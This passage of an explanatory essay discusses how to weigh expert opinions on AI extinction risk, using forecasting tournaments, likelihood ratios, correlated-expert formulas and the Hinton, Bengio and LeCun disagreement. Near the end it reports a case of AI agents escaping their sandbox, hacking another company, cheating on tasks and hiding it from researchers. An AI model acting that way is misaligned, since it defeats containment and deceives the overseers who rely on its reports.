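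This objection doesn't apply to the table of extinction estimates, which compares one group's median with another's. Pooling forecasts also has limits. The median forecasts were slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Most participants were wrong about the Olympiad, so the median was too.

### From two years to a century

Superforecasters are identified by their accuracy on questions that usually resolve within two years, but the extinction question runs to 2100. *Is it so much to ask*, an essay on combined estimates of existential risk, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. It also cites an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that predictions were less accurate when the outcome was further away. Before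 the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The report on the tournament estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to begin to find out whether forecasters who are accurate in the short run are also accurate in the long run.

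Waiting almost eighty years to see whether AI causes extinction won't directly settle which group's forecast was right, because survival would be very weak evidence. If you start out thinking the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right probability, and humanity reaches 2100 without being wiped out by AI, your belief in the experts' figure should fall only from 50% to 49.3%. That outcome has a probability of 97% under the experts' figure and 99.62% under the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of about 0.974. Extinction caused by AI would favour the experts' figure by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

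Questions that resolve sooner can tell us more about which group forecasts better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, that would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, that the experts had understood the pace of AI better. It would be much weaker evidence that they were right about extinction, which depends on much more than when artificial general intelligence arrives.

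### Polling palaeontologists about a dinosaur's colour

Some critics think no amount of scoring will make these probabilities worth collecting. Blake Richards, an AI researcher affiliated with the Mila institute in Montreal, argued this with an analogy in 2023. Suppose a palaeontologist wants to know what colour a dinosaur was, but the evidence is sparse and tenuous. The honest response is to admit that she doesn't know. If she instead asked her colleagues to put probabilities and confidence intervals on different colours, the result would look scientific, but palaeontologists as a group would know no more about the colour than before. Richards calls this exercise "science theater".

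Richards in effect claims that every colleague's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so polling thousands of people instead of ten doesn't help. If that is true of AI, it explains why pooling worked in the tournament but may not work for extinction. Taking the median improves accuracy when individuals each know something and make different mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

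The comparison with palaeontologists fits some questions about AI better than others. In 2022 AI researchers clearly had some evidence about progress, because they gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did. They can also run experiments on existing systems, which palaeontologists can't do with a dinosaur. The comparison fits much better when the question is whether a system far more capable than any today would kill everyone. Even there, the evidence might improve unexpectedly. In 2010 palaeontologists worked out the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from microscopic traces of pigment in the fossils. Polling them a few years earlier wouldn't have revealed the colours, but it would have been wrong to conclude that nobody could ever find out.

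Richards's advice to admit ignorance is harder to follow when somebody has to make a decision. A museum that wants a life-sized model of the dinosaur has to paint it some colour. Similarly, every AI policy relies on somebody's guess about the future, as Grace argues in defence of the surveys. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* acknowledges that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting until it is too late, but adds that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. That is reasonable, but to rank AI nearer to aliens than to pandemics, an official needs at least a rough idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

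Richards objected to making extinction from AI a global priority like climate change, but not to people studying it. He would have supported the Center for AI Safety's statement if it had called extinction something researchers "need to consider". He thought AI was where climate science had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear, and that many newly worried people had overreacted to their surprise at the latest models. He gave no numbers for these judgements about how strong the evidence is and how soon the danger might arrive. That avoids false precision but makes the judgements harder to check later.

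## Combine the opinions into one judgement

A person who has heard several conflicting opinions about AI still needs one belief. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts without becoming one. Here is each of them, applied to AI risk:

1. The experts' arguments. Ask a researcher who dismisses the risk which step of the case fails, and a researcher who warns of it which step they are least sure about.
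2. Agreement from other experts. Surveys and open letters offer plenty of this, but it is hard to tell how many of the people who agree have thought about it separately.
3. Other people's appraisals, including degrees and prizes. In AI these mostly reward people for making systems work.
4. Interests and biases. Company researchers have salaries to protect and safety researchers have a cause.
5. Track records. AI researchers have records on AI progress, but nobody has one on AI catastrophes.

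Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if we can't follow how they do it.

Goldman points out that a layperson often can't judge an expert's argument, because they can't tell whether its technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. A layperson can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which is some sign of who knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much worse sign, since people can practise those. Comparing how experts handle objections doesn't help much with AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so neither obviously lacked understanding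 of the subject.

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. The studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Still, we learn little from a company's praise for its own drug, though we would learn a lot if it criticised the drug.

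### From several opinions to one number

To combine opinions, start with the belief you held before you heard any of them. Express it as odds and multiply by each opinion's likelihood ratio, which is above 1 if the opinion is evidence for a catastrophe and below 1 if it is evidence against one. Suppose you start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and hear from three people. The ratios are invented:

- An AI researcher who has never studied the risk dismisses it (0.8).
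- An employee of an AI company warns of it, against their own interest (2).
- A forecaster with a good record is sceptical (0.7).

The product is 0.8 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.12, so your odds become 1.12 to 9, a probability of about 11%. You end up slightly more worried even though two of the three people told you not to worry, because the warning was more informative than the two dismissals combined.

The result depends heavily on how informative you think that warning was:

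| Ratio for the employee's warning | Product of all three | Belief, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (they would probably have warned anyway) | 0.62 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.12 | 11% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 10 (they would almost never warn without good reason) | 5.6 | 38% |

If you ignored the AI researcher, by contrast, the 11% would rise only to 13%. So the time you might spend deciding whether that researcher deserves 0.8 or 0.9 is better spent finding out what the employee had to lose, and how many colleagues had the same chance to speak and said nothing.

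Nobody can measure these ratios for AI risk, but if you write them down, you can see which opinion you are relying on, and someone who disagrees can point to the number they would change.

The starting belief matters even more. Someone who hears the same three people ends at 1.1% if they started at 1%, and at 53% if they started at 50%. It is also easy to count an opinion twice. If your 10% came from reading about a survey of AI researchers, you have already used their opinions, and the first person in the example shouldn't change your estimate again. Another easy mistake is to treat an expert's probability as a ratio. When a forecaster says 1%, the number to multiply your odds by depends on how much more often such forecasters say 1% when there is no danger than when there is, and it need not be 0.01.

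### Why a hundred researchers are not a hundred pieces of evidence

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each person makes mistakes independently of the others. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so once you know the guru's opinion, each follower's agreement has a ratio of 1, and even a thousand followers add no further evidence.

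The same is true of less devoted followers. Suppose a follower repeats 80% of the guru's true opinions and 80% of the false ones. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is still 1. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person would have been more likely to disagree if the first were wrong.

Goldman describes two ways a second person's opinion can add to the first's. The second person may have evidence of their own, like another eyewitness to the same crime. Or they may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first person hadn't considered, and still found the reasons convincing. The opinion of an AI researcher who spent a month trying to refute the case for AI risk and failed is therefore stronger evidence than the opinion of one who read a headline about it, although a survey counts them equally. A small group of independent people can also outweigh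 a large group of followers. Goldman says he wouldn't favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is true in general. It could fail, for example, if the followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If a thousand careful people each compared several gurus and picked the same one, their choice would be evidence about that guru, even if none of them had studied the subject. That might apply to AI researchers who defer to a respected colleague, if they chose the colleague for good judgement about risk and not for good papers on image recognition.

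Most experts are neither clones nor strangers. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula for the cases in between, which Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published in 1985. If every pair of experts has the same correlation r between their errors, then n experts are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing the average of correlated estimates with the average of independent ones. Averaging n independent estimates of equal quality reduces the variance of the error to 1/n of what it was for one estimate. When the errors have a correlation of r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging doesn't cancel the error that everyone shares. For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 100/20.8, or about 4.8 independent experts.

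| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 2,778 (as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey) | 2,778 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The total cannot exceed 1/r, however many experts you add. When r is 0.2, that limit is five. Surveying several thousand researchers instead of a hundred therefore shows much more accurately what researchers think, but adds hardly any information about whether they are right.

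Suppose a hundred AI researchers dismiss the risk and each dismissal has a ratio of 0.8. As a rough guide, you can treat them as 4.8 independent dismissals. Their combined ratio is 0.8 to the power of 4.8, or about 0.34, which takes a 10% belief to about 4%. If you treated them as independent, you would multiply by 0.8 a hundred times and end up at about 1 in 44 billion. No hundred people who haven't studied a subject could justify that much confidence. The same discount applies to warnings. A hundred warnings with a ratio of 1.25 each would take you from 10% to about 25%, and not to near-certainty. (The guide is rough because the formula is about averages of numerical estimates, while a dismissal is closer to a yes or a no.)

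The correlation of 0.2 is invented. Nobody can calculate the real correlation between AI researchers' errors about extinction until the right answer is known, and figures from other professions are only a rough guide. Broomell and Budescu report a correlation of 0.60 between forecasts of *Time* magazine's page sales by 13 of its staff. Studies of other experts found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of this agreement may come from people being right, since two perfect forecasters would always agree, so these figures can't be used in the formula unadjusted. Even so, 0.2 may well be too low for AI researchers.

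Experts' opinions correlate because they look at the same data, train in similar ways and read one another's work. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that a further correlated expert usually adds "very little". The psychologist Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding someone who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding someone more accurate. After listening to ten AI researchers, you would probably learn more from a specialist in terrorism or regulation than from an eleventh AI researcher, even a more distinguished one.

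### When you can judge the reasons yourself

The calculations so far use only people's conclusions, but people also give reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that a speaker's standing should matter much less once you can assess those reasons. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If you know nothing else, you should believe the geologist far more readily. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has at best a small advantage.

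The reasoning runs along a chain. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence persuades experts. An expert's belief is a sign that good evidence exists somewhere. Once you have seen and understood the evidence, the sign has little left to tell you:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not you also know that it is night.

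Yudkowsky admits that nobody can completely avoid relying on authority, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take thirty years of experience. One reader added that a published argument is often only a small part of what convinced its author. Another warned that audiences overestimate their ability to follow technical arguments, and that popular cranks are often better than experts at pointing out apparent flaws.

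In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky named global warming as a subject where people shouldn't follow this advice. So many observations bear on it that someone who tried to check them all would do even worse than someone who tried to pick the right authority. The case for AI risk is easier for an outsider to examine, because much of it is reasoning rather than measurements. But it can also mislead an outsider more easily, because a weak step can be hard to notice in an argument that sounds sensible.

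Your own verdict on an argument therefore needs a likelihood ratio too. Suppose a good writer can convince you of 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Your being convinced then has a ratio of only 2, the same as the employee's warning. If the same writer can convince a specialist of 90% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, the specialist's verdict has a ratio of 9, so it is still worth hearing after you have read the argument yourself.

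*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and questions whether laypeople can judge the experts any more reliably than they can judge the issue. If that is right, a layperson can't rely much on either judgement, which is a reason to keep any conclusion about AI risk tentative.

People who find Yudkowsky's case for AI risk too hard to assess have to rely on his record, as they would with anyone else. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident that AI would improve in a sudden leap. The arguments for a leap had significant gaps, and later work on slower progress won over a number of people. But old arguments are much harder to judge than old forecasts. After readers objected, the essay's author offered to qualify or drop another example, because Yudkowsky's meaning could be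 read more favourably.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about the technology.

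Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026 he called it "a significant chance" in an interview with Kennedy, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). However, his "independent personal assessment" is more than 50%, according to *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The word "independent" suggests that he has already adjusted the lower figure for his colleagues' opinions. If so, averaging Hinton's 10% to 20% with LeCun's opinion counts the sceptics twice.

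Bengio's warnings are just as recent. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026) quotes one in its headline from 24 November. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers he trained or influenced, Bengio admits that he long played down colleagues' arguments about the danger. He blames motivated reasoning, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and says he couldn't keep this up after ChatGPT. Such a painful change of mind is better evidence than a worry he had always had. It also shows that a Turing Award winner can misjudge the subject for years.

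LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. On 12 October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He runs a company, AMI Labs, and says AI needs a new kind of system that understands the physical world, so he has a commercial reason to have a low opinion of his rivals' technology. Hinton and Bengio have staked their reputations on the opposite view of the risk.

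All three have the same prize, so it can't settle the matter, and neither can their most famous success. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* credits them for sticking with neural networks through years when little came of them, but argues that they did so partly because they liked the networks' resemblance to the brain, which probably isn't why the networks work so well. None of them foresaw how fast AI would progress in the years before the essay appeared. The essay recommends giving the three researchers' opinions more weight than most other people's, but giving any single expert's opinion less weight on AI risk than on most subjects.

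Counting the dispute as two votes to one would also be a mistake. LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. People with so much shared training probably share many errors, so even if all three agreed, they would count as far fewer than three independent opinions. Their shared background also makes it unlikely that one knows a fact about neural networks that the others have missed. They more likely disagree about things that building neural networks doesn't teach, such as how well companies will design safeguards.

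Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The charge deserves an answer despite Huang's financial interest in AI. Hinton replied that rogue agents communicating with one another had sounded like science fiction a few years earlier and now exist. One correct prediction refutes Huang's claim, but it does little to support a risk estimate of 10% to 20%. Hinton also said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good reason to act on a risk that high, but it isn't evidence for the estimate.

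Comparing the three is more useful on a case they have all discussed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun says that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, described AI agents that had recently acted "against instructions", escaped to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it. Hinton says in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) that people told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents then cooperated and deceived the researchers.

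These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The agents may have pursued their task by means that nobody had approved. A leaky sandbox explains how they got out, but not why they tried to or why they hid it. Hinton mainly worries about this kind of behaviour, which he expects from AI systems that adopt their own subgoals. LeCun's explanation still matters, because the danger is much smaller if better sandboxes would reliably stop such behaviour.

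LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, which may be true but doesn't address Hinton's worry about future systems. His better point was that AI improves gradually and in many areas, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that developing it with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. Gradual progress would give developers time to find and fix mistakes. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could change the next aircraft. Hinton's answer is that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". A reader can see, without knowing who won which prize, that they disagree about whether early failures will be small enough to learn from.

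### What a split among experts shows

The disagreement extends well beyond these three. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He also said that many of the worried young people at AI companies are naive and do no engineering. This second criticism is about the speakers, and it can't apply to Hinton or Bengio.

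*But experts don't all agree about the risks!* treats the disagreement as a bad sign. It suggests that nearly all Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, whereas the most decorated AI researchers disagree about the dangers of AI. This disagreement marks AI as an immature field, which is worrying because AI companies "grow" their systems through training, without understanding how they work inside. Immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, couldn't have built a bomb. The supplement compares AI companies to physicists who keep growing larger explosives while arguing about what makes them explode.

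The figure of a hundred out of a hundred is a guess, not a poll result, and the question about nuclear war is easier because everyone knew the bombs were built to destroy. A closer parallel is Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues could show by calculation that it wouldn't. AI researchers have no comparable theory to settle their argument, which supports the claim that the field is immature. The supplement is less fair in suggesting that those who dismiss the risk offer little counterargument, since LeCun does offer some.

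The split could also mean that nobody knows how large the risk is. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the lack of consensus among researchers and calls putting numbers on the risk "pseudo-quantification". On this view, Hinton's 10% to 20% and LeCun's zero are both speculation, and a government shouldn't base policy on either.

On both readings, AI researchers don't understand advanced AI well enough to settle the question. The readings differ on what should happen in the meantime. Not knowing the answer isn't a reason for a low estimate of the risk. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that the key questions will stay open until it is too late, but still puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

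How a split among researchers should change your belief about AI risk depends on what you expected. A split is less reassuring than agreement that AI is safe, and less alarming than agreement that it is deadly. Someone who thought, as many people did in 2011, that nearly all serious researchers were calm about AI should become more worried on learning that Hinton and Bengio aren't. Someone who has read only open letters about extinction should become a little less worried on learning that LeCun and Jordan disagree. Someone who already knew about the split has no new reason to change their belief.

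Deciding how to act is a separate problem. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, argue that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they rarely send home someone with a dangerous heart problem. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price and Connelly suggest the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The 11% and 4% in the examples above and the superforecasters' 0.38% are all far higher. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure is for a single flight and the others cover decades. But it suggests that someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 11% could still agree that it is too high to ignore.

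A combined judgement of the risk isn't enough to decide what to do about it. A hospital can afford to test many healthy people because a heart trace is cheap, but slowing down AI could delay the new medical treatments that Hinton himself expects from it.
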